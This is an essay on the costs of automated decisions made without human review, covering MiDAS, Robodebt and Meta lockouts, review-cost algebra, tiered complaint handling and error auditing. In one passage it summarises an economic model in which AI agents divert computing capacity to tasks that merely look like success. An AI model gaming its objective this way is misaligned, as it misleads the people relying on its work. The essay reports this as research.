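# Who Pays When Automated Decisions Fail and No Person Reviews Them

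## What human review does, and three ways it disappears

Companies and public agencies use software to make many decisions about individual people, such as whether a benefit claim is honest, whether a photograph breaks a platform's rules or whether a payment looks like fraud. Employees used to check many of these decisions before they took effect, and others answered complaints. Where an organisation has cut either group, someone still bears the losses from mistakes those employees would have caught or corrected.

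Brian Russell, an electrician in Zealand, Michigan, learned that the state had accused him of unemployment fraud only after it took $11,000 from his 2015 tax refund. At the time, the state's fraud-detection software, MiDAS, was automatically charging people with fraud. Russell called the agency "probably hundreds of times", and when someone finally answered, they told him he had missed the 30-day window to appeal. He had declared bankruptcy by the time a judge dismissed the charge, as Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) recounts.

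### The terms

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or a case without a person judging that case first. British law is similar. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the main difficulty is defining "meaningful". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the term in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved has to understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, have authority to alter the decision, and step in before it reaches the individual. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because nobody has looked at the cases outside the sample. California's regulators use nearly the same definition, which the law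 firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

The ICO excludes cases where a business sets a rule in advance, such as which payment cards it accepts, and a machine applies it, because the regulator treats the decision as the business's own. That exclusion is unhelpful for working out who bears the cost of mistakes. A lawyer for Michigan claimants told Undark that MiDAS followed rules nearly that crude, such as accepting the employer's account whenever employer and worker disagreed. A worker falsely accused by a fixed rule is no better off than one falsely accused by a statistical model, so fixed rules also count as automated decisions here, provided nobody judged the case.

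Human review means a person examines a case and can change the outcome, before or after it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, distinguishes people whose judgement helps make the decision from people outside the process who can only veto, modify or confirm its result. Escalation means handing a case from software, or from a junior employee, to a person with authority to settle it.

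An appeal is the affected person's request that the organisation reconsider a decision. It need not lead to human review, since a second program may decide it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of public submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions, notes one proposal to have a trusted third party's algorithm decide appeals. Appeal processes also differ in how much evidence they require. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and argues that a person who can show a serious possibility of error should get a review. An organisation that requires the stronger evidence at the outset makes people prove their case before anyone has looked at it.

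The deployer is the company or agency that uses an automated system to decide cases, and the vendor is the company that built or sold it. In Michigan the deployer was the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which hired three private companies to develop MiDAS and related software.

A wrongful action, or false positive, occurs when an automated system acts against someone it should have left alone. In *What can I do if I've been locked out*, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner advises people whose social media accounts were locked because the platform's software wrongly flagged them for posting child abuse material. A missed case, or false negative, occurs when the system fails to act when it should, such as when a platform leaves a hijacked account online after the owner's friends have reported it.

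External cost is the part of a failure's cost that falls on anyone other than the deployer. Michigan refunded most of Russell's money, but he went without diabetes treatment in the meantime, which cost the agency nothing.

### What a reviewer is for

The usual reason for having a person check a machine is to catch its errors, and there is decent evidence that people can. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of an algorithmic risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score they saw was a wrong estimate, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Michigan, an audit by the agency found that 93 percent of about 22,000 computer-only fraud charges were wrong, compared with 44 percent in a set where people had played some part. The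 two sets contained different cases, so review alone may not explain the gap, and 44 percent is still a terrible error rate for any process with a person in it.

How the work is set up seems to matter a good deal. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports that using tools that give direct answers was associated with heavier reliance over time, and that this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious mistakes.

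A reviewer can also hear facts that the file lacks. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that began in 2015, raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income evenly over the year. Recipients told Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the benefits agency Centrelink, that the tax summary covered the whole year although they had worked for only part of it (Coade 2024). Rechecking the arithmetic would have found no error. Facts like these mostly arrive after the decision, because people often learn from it that there is a case against them. Even a careful check beforehand therefore cannot fully replace a hearing afterwards.

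Human review can also catch faults that affect many cases at once. A clerk's slip usually stays in one file, whereas software can repeat the same faulty decision across thousands. Matthew Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives this as one reason people need a way to challenge such decisions, and adds that challenges show organisations defects they would not otherwise have found. Staff who take the complaints are well placed to see the pattern. Taylor told her superiors in 2016 that the debts were inaccurate, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour*. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and that she retired in 2017 with the scheme still running. Review of this kind therefore also needs someone more senior to act on what staff notice.

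Review also gives the affected person someone to hold responsible. The writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement that keeps affected people's reactions from influencing the system that made the decision an "accountability sink". Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel clerk who can offer a voucher but no room, because a distant executive cut the cleaning staff. Similarly, in the Michigan court documents available by 2020, none of the people who made or approved the automated system admitted responsibility for it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which describes the ability to contest a decision as "a credible second look", draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for the point that having to give reasons disciplines officials. A reviewer who has to write down why a charge stands has a motive to read the file.

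### No check, no one to reach, no authority

Organisations lose human review in three separate ways, which public argument tends to run together.

One way human review disappears is that nobody checks the decision before it takes effect. Michigan laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud claims, and the agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 were handled from start to finish without human involvement. The Australian department behind Robodebt dropped its human checks of debt notices in 2016. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) covers a more recent case, in which a government system automatically and unlawfully cancelled 964 job-seeker payments between April 2022 and July 2024.

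A missing human check matters more when the harm arrives quickly. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer a higher credit limit, and no person is involved unless the customer objects. Most customers can tolerate that. In another, a bank account is frozen, which can cause a customer to miss a rent payment before any complaint gets through. The check can also disappear while the staff stay in place, if a clerk approves whatever appears on the screen. Spatola calls this "procedural theater". The ICO (2026), in the impact assessment that accompanies its guidance, reports evidence that organisations are inconsistent in applying meaningful human involvement.

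Human review also disappears in a second way, when the person affected by a decision cannot reach anyone afterwards. Michigan had an office, a phone line and a right of appeal, but its auditor found that the line received more than 260,000 calls during business hours in one month of 2014 and that about 90 percent went unanswered. In September 2026 Meta shut down the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a marketing worker in Toronto. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which cites Canadian press reports, she paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed came with human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake, and Ault had no way to find out because the company never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken.

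The remaining way to lose human review is for a person to answer but be unable to help. A Facebook subscriber named Lukács, who also paid for enhanced support, told Global News that Meta could not identify why it had restricted his account. Meta's website promised help from human agents, but he said, "There was just no one to talk to." Formal authority may not be enough either. InDaily (2023) reports that Luke Baker, an authorised review officer at Centrelink during Robodebt whose job was to reconsider debts, told a public inquiry that the explanation that used to accompany each debt was missing and that staff had no training in how to review decisions made by averaging. This loss is the easiest for an organisation to overlook, because its call statistics can look excellent.

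Each loss needs a different remedy. More phone staff would have helped Russell, but would do little for Lukács if the new agents were as powerless as the old ones. The law also treats the losses differently. For significant decisions that software takes alone, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires organisations to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These protections mainly apply after the decision. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, describes the provisions, in effect since 5 February 2026, as a move from general prohibition to a more permissive regime with safeguards. British organisations may therefore make many important decisions without a prior human check, as long as a person is available later, though the limits are tighter where sensitive data are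 involved.

Stewart lists more ways a challenge can fail than these three. For example, people may never learn the reason for a decision, may learn it but be unable to test it, or may win and see nothing change, as when a bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was.

### Who can end up paying

The person wronged is usually harmed first, losing time as well as money. Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal, and said that prospective consulting clients could no longer see her work. Third parties are harmed as well. ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* reports that a building contractor lost his business's Instagram page because it was connected to the email address of a woman whose account Instagram had suspended, wrongly, she said.

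Some of the work moves to regulators and courts. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general wrote to Meta about hijacked and locked accounts, in a letter that the National Association of Attorneys General published as *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024). They called the complaints "a substantial drain on our office resources" and wrote, "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company." New York's office received 73 complaints about takeovers in 2019 and 783 in 2023. The attorneys general noted that the rise came around the time Meta laid off some 11,000 employees, but said they could not be certain the two were connected. More attempts to steal accounts could also explain the rise.

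The deployer pays when it compensates people, loses customers or has to rebuild what it cut. The commentator Mark Neely (2026), in *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)*, recalls that Commonwealth Bank in Australia replaced 45 customer service roles with an AI voice system in 2025, then reversed course within weeks and apologised. A vendor pays if the deployer can recover money under their contract or a court holds the vendor liable. An insurer pays if either of them has a policy that covers the failure, and will try to recover the money through premiums. Front-line employees, whom people most often forget, take the angry calls and sometimes suffer worse. Naomi Neilson (2026), in *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment*, reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, has a pending lawsuit against the Australian government, alleging that she was mistreated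 after she raised concerns about the scheme.

When a public agency deploys the system, taxpayers pay for its mistakes. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to people it had falsely accused, according to an explainer on MiDAS from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Australia's government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under Robodebt, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed, according to the news agency AAP. A firm compensates customers with its owners' money, which gives the owners a reason to care how the mistake happened. An agency uses public money, some of which comes from the people it wronged, and they cannot take an unemployment claim to a competing agency. The same payout therefore puts less direct pressure on an agency than on a firm, and any pressure on the agency has to come through budgets, courts and elections.

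None of this settles whether removing human review makes things worse overall. Reviewers cost money and take time, and *Conceptualising Contestability* notes that they can have biases of their own and are hard to provide at scale. Suppose a check costs the deployer $10 a case, and dropping it adds an average of $4 in harm, all of it to customers. Total cost falls by $6 a case, but customers are $4 worse off. If the added harm is $10, the total stays the same and customers bear the cost instead of the deployer. If it is $30, the total rises by $20. The deployer saves $10 a case in all three situations, so it can't tell from its own accounts whether the total fell, stayed the same or rose.

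## When a deployer's own costs justify human review, and when they do not

Whether a deployer keeps a human check depends on how much of the harm from removing it the deployer would bear, and simple algebra gives that amount.

### The review rule

Let p be the chance that the software decides a case wrongly, and L the total loss to everyone if the wrong decision stands. Let c be the cost of one human review, r the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and s the deployer's share of L, as a fraction.

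Without review, the expected loss on a case is p × L. With review, the deployer pays c on every case, right or wrong, and an error survives with probability 1 − r, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Subtracting one from the other, everyone together gains from review when

p × r × L > c.

The deployer does the same subtraction with its own money. It loses s × p × L without review and c + s × p × (1 − r) × L with it, so it gains from review only when

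p × r × s × L > c.

The deployer pays the full cost of review but bears only a share s of the harm, so s appears on one side only. Solving for p gives the lowest error risk at which review is worth paying for. This threshold is c / (r × L) for everyone together and c / (s × r × L) for the deployer.

Suppose a review costs $8, a reviewer corrects 80 percent of errors, and an error costs a total of $400, of which the deployer pays 10 percent. Review reduces total costs when the risk of error exceeds 2.5 percent (8 / 320), but it saves the deployer money only when the risk exceeds 25 percent (8 / 32). A deployer that considers only its own costs will therefore not review decisions with risks between 2.5 and 25 percent, although reviewing them would save more than it costs.

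Now give the deployer 10,000 cases, each with an 8 percent risk. The software makes 800 errors, and reviewers would correct 640 of them.

| 10,000 cases | No review | Review of every case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployer's spending on review | $0 | $80,000 |
| Losses that reach the deployer | $32,000 | $6,400 |
| Losses that fall on others | $288,000 | $57,600 |
| Total | $320,000 | $144,000 |

Review costs $80,000 and prevents $256,000 of loss, but the deployer would bear only 10 percent of that loss, or $25,600. A manager who considers only the deployer's costs would be right to cancel the review. The deployer breaks even when its share of the loss reaches 80,000 / 256,000, or about 31 percent. It would review none of these cases below that share and all of them above it. Raising the share from 10 to 25 percent, through damages or other means, would therefore not restore review, but raising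 it to 32 percent would restore all of it.

In principle, the people at risk could pay for the review themselves. Review would save them an average of $23.04 a case, and the deployer would lose $5.44 a case by providing it, so any fee between the two would leave both sides better off. Jasmine Ault and Lukács, the Meta customers who paid for enhanced support, were trying to buy something like this, but they could not tell in advance what they would get. People who do not know they are about to face an automated decision cannot buy review at all.

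Real cases differ in risk, which can make some of them worth reviewing for the deployer. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases carry a 35 percent risk and the rest carry 5 percent, keeping the average at 8 percent. The deployer reviews the risky 1,000, spending $8,000 to save itself $11,200. It skips the other 9,000, where $72,000 of review would have prevented $144,000 of loss. Sorting cases this way also requires a good estimate of when the software is wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested several sorting methods on software that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. Their own estimator ranked the software's errors slightly better than a simple rule based on the software's confidence, but it led to higher costs.

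*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a similar gap between private and joint interests, in which a firm chooses how much AI to deploy when deployment exposes it to cyberattack. If a breach costs outsiders e times what it costs the firm, a planner who counts everyone's losses acts as though the danger were 1 + e times as severe. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm would, and sometimes deploys none where the firm deploys some. In the terms used here, the deployer's share s is 1 / (1 + e), so a share of 10 percent means that outsiders lose nine times what the deployer does.

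A deployer that bears a large share of the losses has a motive to check, but it also has to know the risk. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Knight bore almost all of that loss itself. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, estimate that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, although they had to assume the probabilities behind that figure.

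### Reviewers who are wrong or slow

The example has so far assumed that reviewers only correct errors, but real reviewers also reverse some correct decisions. Of the 10,000 decisions, 9,200 are correct. If reviewers wrongly reverse 1 percent of those, at $400 each, they add $36,800 in losses, and review still saves $139,200 overall. If they wrongly reverse about 4.8 percent, the savings disappear, so reviewers need to be careful when most decisions are already correct.

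According to Yu and colleagues, review raises accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the software on the cases they receive. For the cases in their test, the formula put the break-even reviewer accuracy at about 93 percent, and the measured value fell between 90 and 95. Reviewers can be less accurate and still help if they receive the cases that the software handles worst. People can meet such standards at least sometimes, as the child maltreatment hotline staff did when they resisted wrong scores.

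Human review also takes time. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that when staff took over chats that were beyond the AI's abilities, customers' ratings and repeat contacts were indistinguishable from those in chats that people handled throughout, but the chats took longer. In the worked example, review yields a net gain of $17.60 a case. If review delays every decision and the delay costs the average person more than $17.60, people are better off without it. Reviewing decisions afterwards, only on request, spares most people the wait, but any harm from a wrong decision occurs before the review.

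The deployer's share of the loss also differs between kinds of error. Suppose a bank refunds stolen money, and so bears the whole $400 loss when its software misses a fraud, but bears only 10 percent of the $400 a customer loses when the software blocks an honest payment. With the same reviewers as before, the bank will check payments the software approved once the risk of error passes 2.5 percent, but payments it blocked only once that risk passes 25 percent. The bank can therefore look diligent about missed fraud and careless about wrongly blocked payments, even though it weighs its own costs the same way in both cases.

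Some deployers can even gain money from a wrongful action, making their share of its cost negative. When Michigan wrongly took Brian Russell's tax refund, the state gained money, at least until it returned most of it. A deployer that expects to keep such money has no financial reason to pay for human review at any price.

When AI agents take many steps in a row, one mistake can lead to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model, without estimates from data, in which the harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If that harm starts at about a third of the cost of review, the total cost is lowest when 78 percent of actions go unreviewed. The share falls to 8 percent if the harm starts at four-fifths of the cost of review, and to zero if it starts above that cost. These results count all of the harm, but a deployer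 may bear only part of it. If the harm from an action starts at a little over three times the cost of review and the deployer bears a tenth of it, the total cost to everyone is lowest when a person reviews every such action. The deployer, however, bears harm equal to only about a third of the review cost, so it leaves 78 percent of the actions unreviewed.

### How a complaint process lowers the share

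A deployer can change its own share of the costs of failed decisions, because much of that share reaches it through complaints, and it designs the complaint process. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) gives the standard economic account of how a firm might use that power.

Their model is a game in which a firm organises its customer service and a dissatisfied customer seeks compensation. First-level staff hear every claim but can pay only a limited amount. A manager at the next level can pay more, but the customer must go through extra hassle to reach the manager. Customers differ in how badly the firm has let them down, and some have no legitimate claim. A customer escalates when the extra money is worth more than the extra hassle.

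Suppose first-level staff can offer $20, and reaching a manager takes $30 worth of the customer's time and patience. A customer with a $45 claim accepts the $20, because the manager would add only $25, and the firm keeps that $25 even though it owed it. A customer with a $100 claim goes to the manager and collects the full amount, but still loses $30 in time and irritation, which benefits nobody.

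Dukes and Zhu's main result is that a firm can earn more with this tiered arrangement than without it, because the tiers deter people with smaller claims and people with false ones. In an abstract of an earlier version, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (2016), Dukes adds that tiers are profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough, and predicts that firms will let junior staff pay out more on expensive products.

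The model fits what the researchers saw. *Why is customer service so bad?* describes their look at customer service in more than a dozen companies, including an Indian call centre that barred first-level staff from giving any refund and told callers who insisted to ring the American headquarters during business hours. This is evidence that tiers exist, but not of how much money they save. The two researchers relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries themselves, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020).

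An experiment on a related question gives the hassle theory only partial support. *Firms' complaint handling policies and consumer complaint voicing* presented an online panel with scenarios in which a retailer made complaining easier or harder. Easier access to call centre staff made people expect less difficulty, but only a lenient refund policy significantly changed whether they intended to complain. Intentions in a scenario are weak evidence about people already on hold, but the result suggests that opening a phone line will do little to encourage complaints if the staff who answer it cannot offer a remedy.

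Dukes and Zhu's model can be extended to human review. Suppose an automated decision wrongly costs a customer $400, and a successful complaint makes the deployer repay all of it. If one wronged customer in ten complains successfully, the deployer bears 10 percent of the losses on average. If four in ten do, it bears 40 percent, which is above the 31 percent at which checking cases beforehand pays for itself. A deployer that makes complaining harder therefore weakens its own reason to check decisions. Cutting complaint handling and cutting review each make the other more attractive, though they look like separate savings in a budget.

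Applying the model to AI agents is also an inference, although Dukes and Zhu encouraged it. Their 2019 commentary, *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay*, compared chatbots to first-level staff and described systems that monitor callers' tone and pace and transfer them to a person when they sound angry enough to leave. The comparison seems fair for an agent that cannot give refunds. Such an agent may even make hassle cheaper to impose, since software can stall a customer for much less than a clerk's wages. But a firm could let its agent pay refunds on the spot, which would remove most of the hassle. Customers may also get their own software to wait and argue for them, which would lower the hassle costs that make tiers profitable.

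Dukes and Zhu note that older people find online complaint processes harder and that African American and Latino customers are less inclined to complain than college-educated white customers. If these groups therefore give up more often, a deployer pays a smaller share of the cost of mistakes against them, and its own costs justify less human review of decisions about them.

Firms can reasonably defend hassle as a way to deter false claims. Requiring customers to bring a broken laptop to the shop, for example, stops people who don't have one. Waiting on hold is a much worse filter, because it takes as much time from an honest caller as from a dishonest one, and a liar asking for $400 has more reason to wait than an honest person owed $30. Hassle therefore seems justified when it produces evidence about the claim.

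*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) describes platforms that try to settle claims automatically but send risky ones to human staff, especially requests for a refund without returning the goods. One platform asked for photographs or video, order numbers or the outer box, while another would refund a customer who simply said the item was broken. Merchants had fewer options once a platform had sided with the customer, so they could end up paying for false claims that the platform missed. Human review can help deter fraud, which protects third parties as well as the deployer.

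### Work that costs too much to check

The review rule treats c as a fixed price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI does a growing share of the work while checking it remains expensive. In the model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reveals a coding error in milliseconds, but a bad venture investment may take years to show, and somebody carries the risk until then. Each task also has a verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to make it safe. If checking costs more than that, the work goes ahead unchecked.

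They write the resulting external cost as

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a.

L_a is the amount of work that AI agents do. The verifiable share, s_v, is the fraction of that work that people can affordably check. Alignment, τ, measures from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. (s_v is unrelated to the deployer's share, and L_a is not a loss.) Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people can affordably check 60 percent of it, and alignment is 0.9. The external cost is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 units, which the model subtracts from what the economy could otherwise consume or invest. The cost is zero if people can check everything or if alignment is perfect.

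The reasoning matches the deployer's side of the review rule. A firm accepts unverified work when it expects its own cost of failure to be lower than the cost of checking, and the remaining risk falls on others. The formula is cruder because it counts all misaligned, unchecked work as an external cost, including work whose failure hurts the firm that deployed it. One of the paper's examples is the property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses in 2021 and left the risk on Zillow's balance sheet. Calculating external cost in the sense used here would require subtracting the deployer's share. The formula also gives an amount of work, not a sum of money, so it doesn't show how much any wronged person loses.

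Catalini and colleagues add two points that the simple rule misses. First, people cannot verify some kinds of work, no matter how much the deployer spends. In that case r is close to zero, and raising the deployer's share cannot bring review back, though it may persuade the deployer not to automate the task. Second, automating routine work makes future review more expensive, because junior employees learn to spot errors by doing that work.

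Their model also explains why a deployer may prefer to have a second program check the first. Software checks cost very little, but a checker built like the original tends to have the same blind spots. In the 8 percent example, if an AI check costs 10 cents and catches 20 percent of errors, it saves the deployer 64 cents a case. The deployer therefore buys it and can truthfully report that it checks every decision. But the AI check prevents only $6.40 of total loss per case, whereas a person would prevent $25.60 for $8.

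### Reputation, competition and price

Ten percent may be too low an estimate of the share of error costs borne by a firm that depends on its reputation. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, include reputational and compliance risk in a firm's own costs when it chooses between a person and an AI agent, so a person can be the better choice even when the agent is cheaper to run. In the worked example, the deployer bears $40 of each $400 error and would have to bear $125 before review paid for itself. If each customer who leaves takes $500 of future profit, review pays for itself once about 17 percent of wronged customers leave. Reputation can even lead a deployer to review too much, because profit that moves to a rival is a loss to the deployer but not to society as a whole.

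Some evidence supports this reply. MSI's research recap *Customer Frustration by Design?* warns that deliberately frustrating customers can damage a firm's reputation and eventually its profits. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that companies that need customers to stay for years tend to use fewer tiers and offer more redress. Commonwealth Bank also seems to have been responding to this kind of pressure when it quickly restored the 45 jobs it had cut.

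But reputation works only if wronged people can recognise the mistake, know whom to blame and go elsewhere. Dukes and Zhu expect tiered customer service mainly where competition is weak, and point to airlines, cable companies and internet providers. They note that United Airlines remained highly profitable, with no noticeable loss of market share, after a video of a passenger being dragged off a plane spread in 2017.

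Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, give the most encouraging account of how competition for customers can improve service. In their model, a firm decides how many live agents to employ, how far to train a chatbot and how long staff should work on a problem before passing it on. Customers see how well each channel performs and choose accordingly. In the numerical examples, adding a chatbot does not always reduce staffing and can lead the firm to have its live agents give better service. A firm could well behave this way when customers can judge its service in advance. The result does not apply well to a frozen account or a fraud charge, because few people choose a bank by how it treats those it wrongly suspects.

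Competition also acts through market prices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks that merely look like success. Diversion lowers wages, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable and so discourages further diversion. But it also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, and no firm accounts for its own contribution to that risk. Firms may then invest too much in AI, although in a version with two industries they can invest too little. Spending more on verification does not necessarily help, because when all firms verify more, wages rise and undo part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can help. The model concerns misdirected computing power, so it bears only indirectly on wrongful decisions about people,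 but it gives little reason to expect prices alone to close the gap.

The remaining reply is that customers get something in return, because software is quick and cheap. In a survey of 400 people for *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), respondents' accounts suggested that chatbots were faster to reach than live agents but resolved fewer requests. Lower costs may also mean lower prices. Zhu thinks firms with generous customer service probably charge more to pay for it. But in the model described in Dukes's abstract, higher hassle costs go with higher prices as well as higher profits.

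Even if the deployer passed on every dollar it saved by skipping review, customers as a group would gain only when p × r × L is less than c, which is when review is not worth its cost for everyone combined. In the worked example, review is worth its cost. Without it, each of the 10,000 customers would get $5.44 off, but 640 of them would each lose $360 that a reviewer would have saved them.

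## How to count the failures and list who paid

Applying the review rule to a real system requires an error rate and a loss per error, and a deployer's own records rarely contain either. The procedure for finding them has five steps: choose the comparison, estimate the true error rate, price each cost, record who paid first and who paid in the end, and look for costs that nobody recorded. The results go into a table called the cost ledger.

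### Fix the comparison

An automated process without human review should be compared with the reviewed process it replaced, including the reviewers' mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewers would have corrected 640 of the software's 800 errors. If they also wrongly reversed 1 percent of the correct decisions, they would have added 92 errors, leaving 252. Removing review therefore added 548 errors, and attributing all 800 to it would overstate the harm by almost half.

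Error rates alone can mislead, because software often decides more cases than people did. Suppose staff used to accuse 2,000 claimants of fraud each year, 10 percent of them wrongly, and software now accuses 10,000, 8 percent of them wrongly. The rate has fallen, but the number of people wrongly accused has risen from 200 to 800. The old process may also have missed more fraud or kept honest claimants waiting, and the comparison should include those harms.

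If the old process left no usable records, the deployer can keep sending a random share of cases to human reviewers and audit the reviewed and automated cases in the same way. If staff choose which cases people review, the two groups will differ from the start, as they did in Michigan's audit.

### Why appeals mislead

Most organisations already count successful appeals, but that count can miss most errors. Suppose software makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 2 percent of them, or 20,000, wrong. Of the people wronged, 5 percent appeal, which makes 1,000 appeals. Of the other 980,000 people, 0.5 percent appeal, which makes 4,900. If 900 of the 5,900 appeals succeed, all of them justified, the reversal rate is about 15 percent. Successful appeals are then 0.09 percent of all decisions, and the true error rate is about 22 times as high.

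The reversal rate and the visible error rate can each change while the software stays the same. If only 0.1 percent of correctly treated people appealed, there would be 1,980 appeals, of which the same 900 would succeed, and the reversal rate would be 45 percent. If the deployer closed the appeal channel, the visible error rate would be zero. Dividing the 1,000 justified appeals by 5 percent would give the right number of errors, but nobody can know that 5 percent of wronged people appealed without finding those who didn't.

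American unemployment insurance provides unusually direct evidence about people who are wrongly denied benefits and don't appeal. In 1997 and 1998, five states drew random samples of denied claims, and investigators interviewed claimants and employers to determine which denials were correct. *The Incidence and Cost of Wrongfully Denied Unemployment Benefits* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2001) compared the findings with the appeals. Of 901 denials for insufficient past earnings, 16 percent were wrong, and none of those workers had appealed. Workers appealed about 28 percent of wrongful denials over how their job ended, and fewer than 9 percent of those over matters such as their availability for work. These decisions predate today's AI, but counting appeals misses people who don't appeal, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

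Some people stay silent because they do not know that they can appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research group KFF, reports that customers appealed fewer than 1 percent of about 85 million denied claims. In KFF's 2023 survey, 51 percent of consumers were unsure whether they had a right to an outside appeal. Many denied claims are duplicates or lack information, so an unappealed denial is not necessarily wrongful. Other people stay silent because they face a demand they cannot easily meet. *Conceptualising Contestability* recounts that Robodebt letters pressed recipients to prove that they did not owe a debt, and that many never contested the notice.

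A high reversal rate is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. In 2024 insurers running Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people, refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5 percent of the refusals were appealed and that 80.7 percent of those appeals overturned the refusal. Successful appeals therefore came to only about 9 percent of all refusals. That is reasonably consistent with an earlier review by HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, which examined a random sample of 250 refusals from June 2019 and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The years differ, though, and an appeal may include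 documents that the insurer had not seen.

### What successful appeals can prove

Successful appeals can establish a minimum number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by employees of Meta, put this as

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

F is the number of wrongful removals, R is the number of removals reversed on appeal, and ε is the share of those reversals that did not correct a real mistake, such as posts restored as a goodwill gesture. The inequality F ≥ (1 − ε)R holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because people who don't appeal can only make R smaller. In the paper's example, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, promises that at most 3 percent of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000. It has broken its promise unless more than 36 percent of the reversals did not correct a real mistake.

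The unemployment study suggests that 36 percent is not a comfortable margin. Claimants in that study got 39 denials about how a job ended reversed on appeal, and the investigators judged that 24 of those denials, or 62 percent, had been correct. The investigators and the appeal officials may have heard different evidence, so some of those 24 are open to dispute. A deployer, or anyone criticising one, should still check a sample of successful appeals before treating them all as errors. The minimum can also be far below the true number of errors, as with the 900 successful appeals and 20,000 errors above.

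Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform can reduce its reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. They also find that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is but does not define accuracy. A platform could count every decision it upholds after a complaint as accurate, and then raise its score by rejecting more complaints.

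### Audit a random sample

In a random audit, someone investigates decisions picked by chance from all those the system made, including the ones nobody appealed. An audit of 1,000 decisions in the example would find about 20 errors. The 95 percent interval, a range of true rates that fit this result, runs from roughly 1.2 to 3.1 percent, or 12,000 to 31,000 wrong decisions. That range is wide, but even its lower end is 13 times the number of errors that appeals revealed. At the earlier price of $8 a review, the audit would cost $8,000, while reviewing every decision would cost $8 million.

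Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. Rare errors are even harder to measure. If 0.1 percent of decisions are wrong, an audit of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of finding none. Where rare mistakes do severe damage, auditors can sample extra cases from the riskiest group and adjust the totals to account for them.

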